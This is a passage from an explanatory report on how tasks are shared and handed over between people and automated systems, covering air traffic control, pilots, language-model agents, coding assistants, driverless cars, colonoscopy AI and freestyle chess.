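| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model | 78.7% | 79.5% |

Participants alone were right on 61.2% of the questions, so both teams achieved augmentation. Neither clearly achieved synergy, since the Llama team's small lead could be due to chance. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, far too low for double counting to do much harm. Participants did not ignore overlap completely, but the data can't show how well they allowed for it. The main problem was that they trusted the machine too little, giving its evidence only about a quarter of the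 weight it deserved.

To see what better-calibrated trust might achieve, the researchers simulated a rule for cases in which the person and the machine disagreed. The rule chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's confidence and the machine's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, it accepted the machine's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real participants, and raised the team's score to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the participants, probably because they could read the machine's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only confidence and accuracy.

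## Who should shift tasks between partners while work is under way?

In nearly all the experiments so far, each case was independent, so which partner judged one X-ray or answered one question did not affect how hard the next one was. But in many jobs, each decision affects the ones after it. An air traffic controller who takes on one problem has less time for the next, and someone who takes over a half-written program has to work with what is already there. In such jobs, the choice between partners comes up many times within one task.

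The person shifts tasks between partners under adaptable allocation, and a program does so under adaptive allocation. *What to Automate* (2013) calls an aircraft's autopilot adaptable because the pilot can change how much it does at any time.

### Why the best partner changes

A rule that sends each case to the partner more likely to get it right ignores what that partner will have to do next. Suppose a controller and a program share the work of resolving conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that will come too close unless one turns. The program can resolve only simple conflicts. The controller can resolve any conflict in four minutes, but only one at a time. A simple conflict appears at minute 0, and a complicated one appears at minute 1 and must be resolved by minute 6.

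| Who takes the simple conflict | When the controller resolves the complicated one |
|---|---|
| Controller | Minute 8, two minutes late |
| Program | Minute 5, one minute early |

At minute 0 the controller is free and may be the better judge, so a rule based only on present conditions would mean choosing the controller. A minute later that choice looks bad and may be hard to reverse.

Too little work is also a problem, because people's attention slips. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* therefore describes the goal as keeping the person's workload within a suitable range, with the machine doing less when things are quiet.

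### What should trigger a shift?

The simplest trigger for shifting a task is an event, such as an equipment failure or the start of a landing. Events are easy to detect, but the same event may overwhelm one person and barely occupy another. A program can instead measure the person's performance and take over a task when errors rise. By then the person is already struggling, and losing a task right after a mistake can feel like a reprimand.

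Bodily signs such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity might give an earlier warning. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) explain why few systems can rely on them yet. The signals are noisy and vary with the person and the situation, and models that interpret them often work poorly on new people. Even a reliable signal of overload doesn't show which task the program should take, or for how long.

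The other option is a model of the operator, which estimates workload from the tasks under way. Vogl and colleagues calculated a workload score for each of 192 combinations of subtasks in their flight simulator. The program could then estimate the pilot's workload over the last 10 seconds and predict it for the next 5. It could make this prediction only because it had a script of upcoming events, which isn't available in a real flight.

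Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies in which tasks could shift between person and machine. Compared with fixed automation or manual control, these arrangements reduced workload (*g* of about 0.50) and improved performance (about 0.35). Shifts triggered by the person's state produced the largest gains, and shifts triggered by performance produced the smallest. That ranking comes mostly from comparisons between studies, so differences in their tasks could explain it. The review also included both adaptive systems, where the machine shifts tasks, and adaptable ones, where the person does, so its averages don't show who should decide.

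### Controllers, a program and a scheduler

Around 1990, Debernard, Vanderhaegen and Millot compared having a person shift tasks with having a program do it. Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues (1996) describe the experiment in *Cooperation between Humans and Machines*. Nine qualified French air traffic controllers managed a simulated sector with 40 to 50 aircraft an hour, enough to overload them. A program called SAINTEX could resolve simple conflicts between two aircraft flying level.

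Each controller worked once without help and once under each of two methods of allocating conflicts. In the first, every conflict began with the controller, who could pass simple ones to SAINTEX and take them back until it was too late for SAINTEX to act. In the second, software estimated how demanding the controller's current tasks were. When the estimate passed a limit, the software gave SAINTEX the simple conflict with the nearest deadline, and the controller could not change that assignment.

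Eight of the nine controllers found working without help the most demanding. Four of them reported the lowest workload when they allocated conflicts themselves, and the other four when the software did. Safety, measured as near misses per conflict, was worst without help and seemed best when the software allocated conflicts. But the controllers disliked that arrangement because they couldn't intervene when SAINTEX had a poor solution.

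This suggests that adaptive allocation helps, but the study had only nine controllers, and the traffic differed from run to run. Near misses also became rarer as SAINTEX took a larger share of the conflicts. The software may have shifted work at better moments, or it may have given SAINTEX more work than the controllers did.

Both arrangements had a flaw. When they were busiest, controllers who allocated tasks themselves also had to predict conflicts and decide who should handle them. The software acted only once demands were already high. If a controller started on a simple conflict during a calm spell and then received a complicated one, as in the example above, the software could not move the simple one.

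French sectors have two controllers. A radar controller talks to pilots and resolves conflicts, while a planning controller sorts incoming traffic and tries to prevent overload. In the researchers' next experiment, the planning controller, who has more time, allocated conflicts either unaided or with a scheduling program called PLAF.

PLAF described each of the radar controller's tasks by when it could start, when it had to be finished, how long it would take and whether SAINTEX could do it. It then looked for groups of tasks that the radar controller couldn't complete without overlaps, and tried to clear each overlap by moving simple conflicts to SAINTEX. In the earlier example, a scheduler that predicted the complicated conflict in time would give the simple one to SAINTEX at minute 0. The planning controller could overrule PLAF and give a conflict back to the radar controller.

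Three pairs of controllers tried this, swapping roles. When working as radar controllers, all of them preferred to have the planning controller allocate conflicts, because the planning controller has more information and gets it earlier. They left about a third of the traffic to SAINTEX but kept checking what it did. They said SAINTEX would be useless in their real control room, where traffic was lighter and solutions had to allow for weather and military zones. These first results come from questionnaires, which measured what the controllers accepted but not whether the scheduler made the traffic safer.

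In a later review, *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems*, Debernard, Guiost and colleagues (2009) trace some of the controllers' reluctance to a difference in strategy. SAINTEX always treated a conflict as a problem between two aircraft, but a controller might want to include a third aircraft nearby in the solution. Their next system, AMANDA, therefore let the controller choose the strategy and then worked out the new flight paths. The controller could thus hand over the calculation instead of the whole conflict.

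Another proposal is to hand over whole flights. In *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, de Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) argue against dividing air traffic control by task, because the partners then have to work one after the other. If each partner had its own aircraft, they could work in parallel, though their work would still overlap when one of the machine's aircraft came into conflict with one of the controller's.

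### Giving a task back for ten minutes

Overload is one reason to shift a task, but it can also be worth returning a task to a person who doesn't need to do it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Their participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system handled the engines. They also had to notice when that system failed.

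The experiment lasted three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everyone did the engine task by hand for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had been missing too many failures did so. The control groups left the engines to the automatic system throughout.

All groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. Two groups were then given the task back for a manual period, and both detected significantly more failures afterward, even though the automatic system was in charge again. A rule that compared the two partners minute by minute would never have shifted the task this way, because the benefit came only after the machine resumed the task.

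The result supports Bainbridge's suggestion that operators should control the system manually for a short time in each shift. It also shows that adaptive allocation can work without sensors, since a fixed timetable was enough. The performance trigger had the advantage of not interrupting attentive people. But the experiment ran for only about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it can't show how often someone on an eight-hour shift would need a manual period.

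### The case for the program and the case for the person

The main argument for adaptive allocation is that people who most need help have the least time to arrange it. They may also misjudge when they need it, as the participants who delegated the wrong photographs did. In an emergency, they may be unable to respond.

*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, provides some support for letting the system shift tasks. Participants tracked a target, managed resources and watched for failures of an automatic system. In one experiment, the system switched the tracking task between manual and automatic control based on participants' brain activity. In another, participants controlled the automation themselves, and they managed resources less well and reported a higher workload than those in the first. Because these were separate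 experiments, other differences between the groups may have contributed.

On the other hand, the person often has information that the program lacks, as the controllers did about the weather. People are also less likely to lose track of a shift they have chosen. And if they remain responsible for the outcome, it seems unfair to give them no say in who does the work.

Vogl and colleagues tested a compromise in which the program proposes a shift and the person decides. Twenty-four US Army aviators each flew four 10-minute simulations, in which they watched warning lights, answered radio calls, tracked a target and managed fuel. The program used the same estimates of workload throughout. In two of the simulations, it lit up a switch to suggest that the pilot hand over a task or take one back. In the other two, it made the change itself, and the pilot could not reverse it. One simulation of each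 kind also had a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for a shift.

| | Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | Time spent looking at the fuel task while the machine did it | Workload rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed, no panel | 0.70 | 18% | 61.1 |
| Suggested, no panel | 0.85 | 12% | 61.8 |
| Imposed, with panel | 0.57 | 33% | 62.2 |
| Suggested, with panel | 0.82 | 14% | 59.9 |

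Pilots understood the situation better and spent less time checking on the machine when they made the decision. Deciding didn't noticeably increase their workload, though extra workload is the main worry about leaving the choice to the person.

The test itself may account for part of the improvement in understanding. One question was which tasks the machine had recently done, and pilots who had just pressed the switches would find that easy to answer. Vogl and colleagues interpret the shorter checks as a sign of trust, but the pilots' ratings of the automation barely differed. Pilots also could not undo imposed shifts, so a program that acts at once but lets the pilot reverse the change might do just as well.

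The report's conclusions about the panel are harder to accept. It states that the panel made multitasking less efficient and left pilots less able to anticipate events, but its own averages indicate the opposite on both. Scores for anticipating events were 0.21 and 0.36 without the panel, and 0.72 and 0.54 with it.

These experiments support having a program watch the workload and propose shifts, with a person deciding whether to accept them. That person need not be the overloaded one, as the planning controllers showed. Imposed shifts make most sense when there is no time to ask or nobody able to answer. But the evidence comes from a few dozen people in simulators, and a pilot in real danger might ignore a lit switch.

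### A maze with two players

Language-model agents can now decide who does what at every step of a task. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a maze game to test how well they do this. A model and a person each control a figure in the same small maze, and the team wins if either figure reaches the exit within ten turns. Only one figure can move per turn. The model sees the whole maze, while the person sees only the area around their own figure.

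On each turn the model chooses whether to move its own figure, give the turn to the person with a suggested direction, or give it to them without advice. The person can ignore a suggestion.

The researchers controlled which partner was more useful by changing the starting positions. If *A* is the number of moves from the model's figure to the exit and *H* is the number from the person's, the person's advantage is

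*A* − *H*,

which was −2, 0 or +2. The better-placed figure always started five moves away. The model had to work out these distances from the map.

Suppose the model's figure starts seven moves from the exit and the person's starts five. If only the person moves, and never takes a wrong turn, the team finishes in five turns. If the model moves its figure once first, the team needs at least six. After two such moves, both figures are five moves from the exit, and the total is seven whichever partner continues. The right choice therefore depends on what the team has already done, and an early mistake can make a later switch pointless.

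Li and colleagues first had each model solve 50 mazes alone. Each model then played 120 games with people, 40 from each kind of starting position. The last three columns show how often it gave the first move to the person:

| Model | Mazes solved alone | Model closer | Equal distance | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
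| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three capable models usually involved the person when the person was closer, and almost never did so without a reason. Command R, a much weaker model from 2024, gave the person the first move more often when the distances were equal than when the person was closer.

The researchers score each model by subtracting how often it moves itself when the person is closer from how often it does so otherwise. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1.00 − 0.175 = 0.825. Command R scores zero because it moved itself in an average of 57.5% of games when the person wasn't closer (70% and 45%) and in 57.5% when the person was.

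How often a model involved the person is a misleading measure of how well it cooperated. Command R gave away 42.5% of first moves across all its games, compared with 27.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Command R was the weaker model and showed no sign of choosing the right moments.

The choice of partner was also only part of Command R's problem. Its teams reached the exit in 45% of games when the person started closer and 17.5% when the model did. Fewer than half of the directions it proposed led towards the exit, whether for its own figure or the person's. GPT-5.6 Sol's teams always reached the exit, and when the person was closer they took an average of 5.45 turns, close to the minimum of five.

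The human players were four of the paper's authors, who knew the purpose of the study and played the same mazes with every model. With so few players, GPT-5.6 Sol's 82.5% has a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 100%. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as a description of these games, not an estimate for people in general.

The maze is also an easy test of allocation because the person's advantage is visible on the map. No model ever handed over the first move without suggesting a direction, which was sensible because only the model could see the route. The person's figure was well placed, but the person contributed very little judgement. In most real work, an agent would have to estimate what the person knows or does better, and this experiment doesn't show whether the same models could do that.

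### Letting an agent run

People working on real projects rarely take such tidy turns. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) presents a test environment in which a person and an agent can both act or send messages at any time. When real users judged the results, the best collaborative agents beat agents that worked alone in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for analysing tables and 66% for writing about related research.

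These margins are large, but they only compare the teams with the agent alone. Establishing synergy would also require showing that the teams did better than a person working without the agent. Travel plans may have benefited most because people planning a trip know their own tastes. The models are two years old, and current agents would need less help with the analysis, though users would still have to tell them their preferences.

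In Cocoa, a research prototype, the user and the agent edit a shared plan in which each step belongs to one of them. The user can reassign or revise steps as results come in. As with the French scheduler, the partners can see upcoming work before it begins, but here the person does the scheduling. Cocoa's approach probably suits research projects better than air traffic control, because a researcher usually has time to read a plan.

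Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, give some idea of how people share control in everyday work. By default, the user has to approve each action, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's analysis. Users can also let the agent proceed without asking. New users do this for the entire session about 20% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. People with 750 or more sessions do so over 40% of the time, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki.

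Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of around 9%, compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. People who approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they have less need to interrupt than people who let the agent run. The figures fit users moving from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The figures don't prove that individual users change in this way. People who dislike the agent may stop using it, so that the experienced users who remain are the more trusting ones. Experienced users may also attempt harder projects, where there is more to interrupt. The figures also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments, which, as in the maze, is more informative than how often they got involved.

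The agent can also start a shift by stopping to ask a question. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that the agent does this about twice as often as people interrupt it. In practice, coding work is both adaptable and adaptive, because the user decides how freely the agent may run, and within those limits either side can return control to the user.

### Driverless taxis that ask for help

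Waymo's driverless taxis use a similar arrangement. When a car meets something its software can't confidently interpret, such as a street partly closed for construction, it can send a question to a remote worker, who sees the view from its cameras. The worker might confirm which lanes are closed or propose a path around the obstacle. According to the company, the software still drives the car and determines whether to use the answer.

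This reverses the roles in the maze, where the model suggested a direction and the person made the move. Here the person supplies a judgement and the machine keeps control, so no one has to take over a moving car remotely. But the car has to detect that it needs help, so a worker can't correct a mistake that the software makes confidently without requesting help. The arrangement also suits only problems that can wait for an answer, such as a row of traffic cones, and the car still has to respond by itself when a child runs into the road.

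## What does shifting tasks back and forth cost?

Waymo's software keeps driving even when a remote worker helps it. In many other systems, one partner has to hand the task over to the other. Even if the second partner is better at the task, the losses from the handover can outweigh the gains.

Suppose that a program running an industrial process makes six errors an hour and an operator makes four, but an operator who takes over makes three extra errors while working out what is going on. Over one hour, the operator makes seven errors and the program would have made six. Over two hours, the operator makes 11 and the program would have made 12. A handover pays off only if

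*advantage per hour* × *hours until the next handover* > *cost of the handover*,

which here means more than an hour and a half. A rule that reassigns the task whenever the other partner looks slightly better could therefore do worse than leaving it alone.

### Losing track of the situation

People who aren't doing a task tend to lose situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in a navigation task where people had help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the program failed, poor awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept.

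More automation seems to make the problem worse. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a trade-off named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. As the degree of automation (DOA) rises, the team does better while everything works, but people do worse when the automation fails. The evidence comes from their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation:

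| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These are correlations between rankings, so a value of 1 would mean that every increase in automation raised the measure, and −1 that every increase lowered it. Only the first result has strong statistical support.

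The damage seemed greatest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but there were only six such experiments, and not all of them included a failure. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, similarly found that people recovered less well from a failure if they had no part in carrying out the task.

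Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students, so the results may not apply to experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, where software helped them carry out procedures. More automation did not make the crews noticeably worse at handling failures, and their situation awareness went up. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, which would make simple laboratory tasks a poor guide to them.

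Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant had failed but the software still worked, so it would be no surprise if the software helped crews deal with the failure. The awareness test asked which readings were important, which a well-trained operator could know without knowing their current values. The study had few crews and did not measure routine performance. The crews' own ratings also suggested that they felt more out of touch as automation increased.

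The objection about the valve is convincing. The experiment suggests that automation doesn't necessarily make experts worse at handling faults elsewhere in a plant, but it doesn't show how they would cope if the software itself failed.

When a failure would be serious, the safest remedy is for the person to keep choosing at least some of the actions, even if routine performance suffers a little. The machine can also list what has changed since the person last had control, because people are bad at spotting changes after an interruption.

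### Taking back the wheel

Researchers have a lot of data on how long handovers take in partly automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all done in driving simulators. On average, drivers took 2.72 seconds to intervene after a request or a dangerous event, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 76 metres in that time.

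Drivers' average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across groups and conditions. The slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown, so they were in no hurry. Drivers also took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They were faster if the situation was urgent, the request to take over used sound or vibration, or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Age made no consistent difference.

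A fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one. An earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, gives average times for the four most common time limits. Liang and colleagues call the time left over the takeover buffer:

| Time available (seconds) | Average time taken | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 2.69 | 3.31 |
| 7 | 3.04 | 3.96 |

Drivers with less time respond sooner, but they tend to overreact and control the car less well. The measured response time ends at the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees, and a rushed driver can do that before understanding the situation.

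Average takeover times are a poor basis for choosing a time limit. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that some individuals take much longer than average, and that collisions are such outliers. Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow drivers, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. About 20% of drivers would respond too late if they had 4 seconds, about 4% if they had 6 seconds, and about 0.3% if they had 10 seconds. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because drivers take longer when they have more time.

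Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers on real roads, with average times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. These drivers were probably watching the road as part of their job, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

A car that hands over control only where it is weak divides work like a program that passes doubtful X-rays to a radiologist, except that an X-ray doesn't change while the radiologist studies it. A car may reach its limits where the lane markings disappear or a stopped vehicle blocks the way, so the driver takes over in a difficult situation, with little time and after a spell of not driving. If the software handles all the easy stretches, the driver also can't use them to readjust to driving before a difficult one.

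The comparison rule for deferral still works, but it has to use the driver's chance of success straight after a handover. Suppose the software gets through a certain kind of roadworks safely 95% of the time and an attentive driver does so 99% of the time, but a driver who gets control 4 seconds beforehand manages only 90%. The car should then keep control, preferably while slowing down, even though an attentive driver would do better.

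An earlier warning helps when the difficulty is foreseeable, as with roadworks on a map. Reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite suggest that less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver and that 10 seems adequate. If the warning comes much earlier, however, drivers may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore favour adapting the time to the driver and the situation, but nobody has yet established how much time each combination needs.

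### A partner who is too fast

Partners who work side by side also have to cope with each other's pace. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, studied the effect of pace in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and deliver onion soup. In one study, 91 people each played with a program that could act in every frame of the game. In another, 85 people each played with the same program, slowed to a human pace with delays taken from games between two people.

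At full speed, these mixed teams delivered only 13% as many soups as pairs of people or pairs of programs, whichever did better. At human speed, they delivered 75% as many.

This apparently huge improvement came partly from an easier comparison, because slowing the program also slowed the pairs of programs that mixed teams were measured against. Suppose that a mixed team delivers 7.5 soups at either speed. Its ratio is 0.13 against two fast programs that deliver 58 soups, and 0.75 against two slow programs that deliver 10. Roessling and colleagues conclude that matching the pace did not improve the teams' overall results. Even with the slower program, mixed teams did worse than two people.

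The change of pace did affect who did what. People did more of every job than the fast program did. The slow program put relatively more of the onions in the pot, while people did more of the plating and delivery.

The program did less despite being faster. It had learned the game with partners that acted as often as it did, so a slow human was unlike anything in its training. Roessling and colleagues suggest training such programs with partners of many speeds. That seems better than slowing the machine down, at least where speed is the reason for using it.

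### The work of running the team

Someone also has to brief the machine, check its results and decide what it should do next. Suppose that a task takes *T* minutes by hand, that the machine succeeds with probability *p*, and that the person redoes every failure by hand. Delegating then saves the person time only if

*briefing* + *checking* < *p* × *T*.

If the machine succeeds 75% of the time, handing over an hour-long task saves time only if briefing and checking take less than 45 minutes. For a 10-minute task, the limit is 7.5 minutes, so small jobs are often not worth handing over, even to a machine that usually gets them right.

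People can easily overlook the work of handing tasks back and forth. In early 2025, the research group METR studied 16 experienced software developers on 246 tasks, randomly allowing or barring AI tools for each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Screen recordings showed them spending less time writing code and more time instructing the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output.

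These developers knew their projects very well, which left less room for AI to help, and agents have improved a lot since then. A better agent raises *p*. But people also give better agents longer and more complicated tasks, which can take longer to check.

One person can supervise several agents if each runs for long enough on its own. If each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, a person can keep five busy, because each 25-minute cycle has room for five 5-minute check-ins. If the person also needs 2 minutes each time to remember what the agent was doing, the number falls to three. Even three agents leave the person little time for anything unexpected.

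The experienced Claude Code users in the previous section seem to have reduced this work by no longer approving every action, but they still had to notice when to interrupt. Watching a machine can be as demanding as doing the task. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found similar mental workload in partly automated and manual driving.

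One remedy is to check most carefully where errors are likely or would do serious damage. A developer might let an agent edit files freely but require approval before it deletes data or publishes anything. The developer can also ask for automated tests with every change, so routine checking takes less time.

### Losing the skill

A person who relies on a machine may get worse at the task without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced a program that marks suspected growths on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days and not on others.

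The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Before, without AI | After, without AI | After, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The drop from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.009), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the missed growths may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

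If the drop is real, it also affects how we should measure the benefit of AI. Detection with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than in unassisted examinations from the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in unassisted examinations before AI arrived, although the second difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials have overestimated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it.

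The drop may have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the extra workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead.

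Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the patients before and after probably differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The study also lacked data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions seasonal variation as another possible cause. The two clinics with the highest initial detection rates had the largest drops, as we would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

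Later results are more encouraging. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the two periods without AI. The less experienced doctors were still learning, though, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

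Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have done worse only because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once they stop using it. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a three-year study at a Japanese hospital, counts against this. The hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms, and detection in the other half did not decline. The Polish drop may therefore have had a local cause, although doctors in different places may also respond to AI differently.

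The usual remedy for lost skill is regular practice, as Bainbridge recommended. The Polish doctors already had plenty of it, since they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after the program arrived. If AI did cause the drop, a change in attention is a more likely explanation than a lack of practice. An experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that doctors moved their eyes less when the program was on, and this habit might persist when it is off. Practice alone may not reveal a decline, so clinics could track each doctor's detection rate without AI and tell them if it falls.

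### Designing for joint work

Many of these costs depend on how well the partners can follow and influence each other. In 2004, Gary Klein and colleagues listed ten things a machine needs to be a good team player. By their account, both partners have to commit to working together and maintain a shared understanding of the situation. Each has to have a working model of what the other intends, behave predictably, show its own state and read the other's. The person must be able to redirect the machine. The partners also have to negotiate goals, plan together, draw each other's attention to what matters and keep the effort of coordinating low.

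The autopilot in the Nagoya crash lacked several of these abilities. Still, the list is more a set of goals for designers than a specification.

In 2014, Matthew Johnson and colleagues proposed a more concrete method called interdependence analysis. The designer breaks a task into steps and rates each partner on every step, first as the one doing it and then as a supporter. A partner may be able to do a step reliably, with occasional failures, only with help, or not at all. Its support may be essential, may make the step faster or more reliable, or may be impossible. The designer then works out what each partner must be able to see, predict and direct for the useful combinations to work.

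Here is a simplified analysis for a partly automated car that meets a closed lane:

| Step | Who can do it | Who can support it | What they must see | What they must predict | What they must direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the closure | Car, with occasional failures; driver, if watching | Driver can report a closure the car has missed | Driver: what the car has detected | Driver: where the car may need help | Driver: tell the car about a closure |
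| Choose a lane and speed | Either | Each can check the other's choice | Driver: the car's plan; car: whether the driver is watching | Driver: when the car will change lane | Driver: pick a different lane or speed |
| Merge | Driver; car, except in dense traffic | Car can watch the blind spot while the driver steers | Both: who is steering | Both: the other's next move | Driver: take or return the steering |
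| Stop if merging fails | Car; driver, if ready | Driver can suggest a safer place | Driver: that the car is stopping | Car: whether the driver will respond in time | Driver: change where the car stops |

A simple list of who does what would leave out much of this. The first row shows the need for a way to tell the car about a closure, which could prevent a handover. In the third, the car can keep helping after the driver takes the wheel. In the last, the driver may not be ready, so the car must be able to stop safely without help.

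Johnson's team used this approach in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which people operated a simulated disaster-response robot. The team came first out of 26. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from one win how much was due to the method and how much to the team's other strengths.

The designer's knowledge of the partners also limits how useful the table is. An entry such as "with occasional failures" leaves out which closures the car misses, and a driver would need to know that to watch for the right ones.

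## What work is left for the person when the machine is stronger at most of it?

Interdependence analysis assumes that the person can still do some of the steps well. That can stop being true, as it did in chess. Programs had overtaken the best human players by the mid-2000s, but people kept playing in teams with them.

### Freestyle chess

From 2005 to 2008, a company in Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online "freestyle" chess tournaments, in which players could use any help they liked. Some entrants let a chess program, called an engine, play by itself. Others formed a centaur, a team in which a person consults one or more engines and then chooses the move. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a centaur consistently took first place.

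Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won the 2005 PAL/CSS Freestyle chess tournament using three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, whereas a grandmaster is usually rated about 2500. Grandmasters with engines had seemed to have the advantage earlier in the tournament. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers, as ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports.

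Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). In each position they picked a few candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each of them explored different candidates, and they then compared the evaluations of two engines. They knew how each engine tended to evaluate certain kinds of position, and that engines of the time searched only a limited number of moves ahead, so Cramton and Stephen followed promising lines further themselves.

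They had also prepared thoroughly. Their preparation covered the first 17 moves of the game against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov that put them ahead in the final. Later in that game, they rejected the move that almost all the engines preferred, because a different one would force Dobrov to move his queen before advancing his central pawns.

The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) quotes former world champion Garry Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine could beat a strong player with a machine by using a better process. One tournament is thin evidence for this. Cramton and Stephen had low ratings, but they knew their openings and engines very well, and luck may have helped.

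Their advantage didn't last. By June 2007, about half of the 112 entrants in the qualifying tournament let their engines play automatically. Nickel (2007) reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that an engine running on 32 processors came first and that five of the ten finalists were engines playing alone. Cramton and Stephen's team came 54th. The organisers were considering longer games, partly to give people a better chance to contribute.

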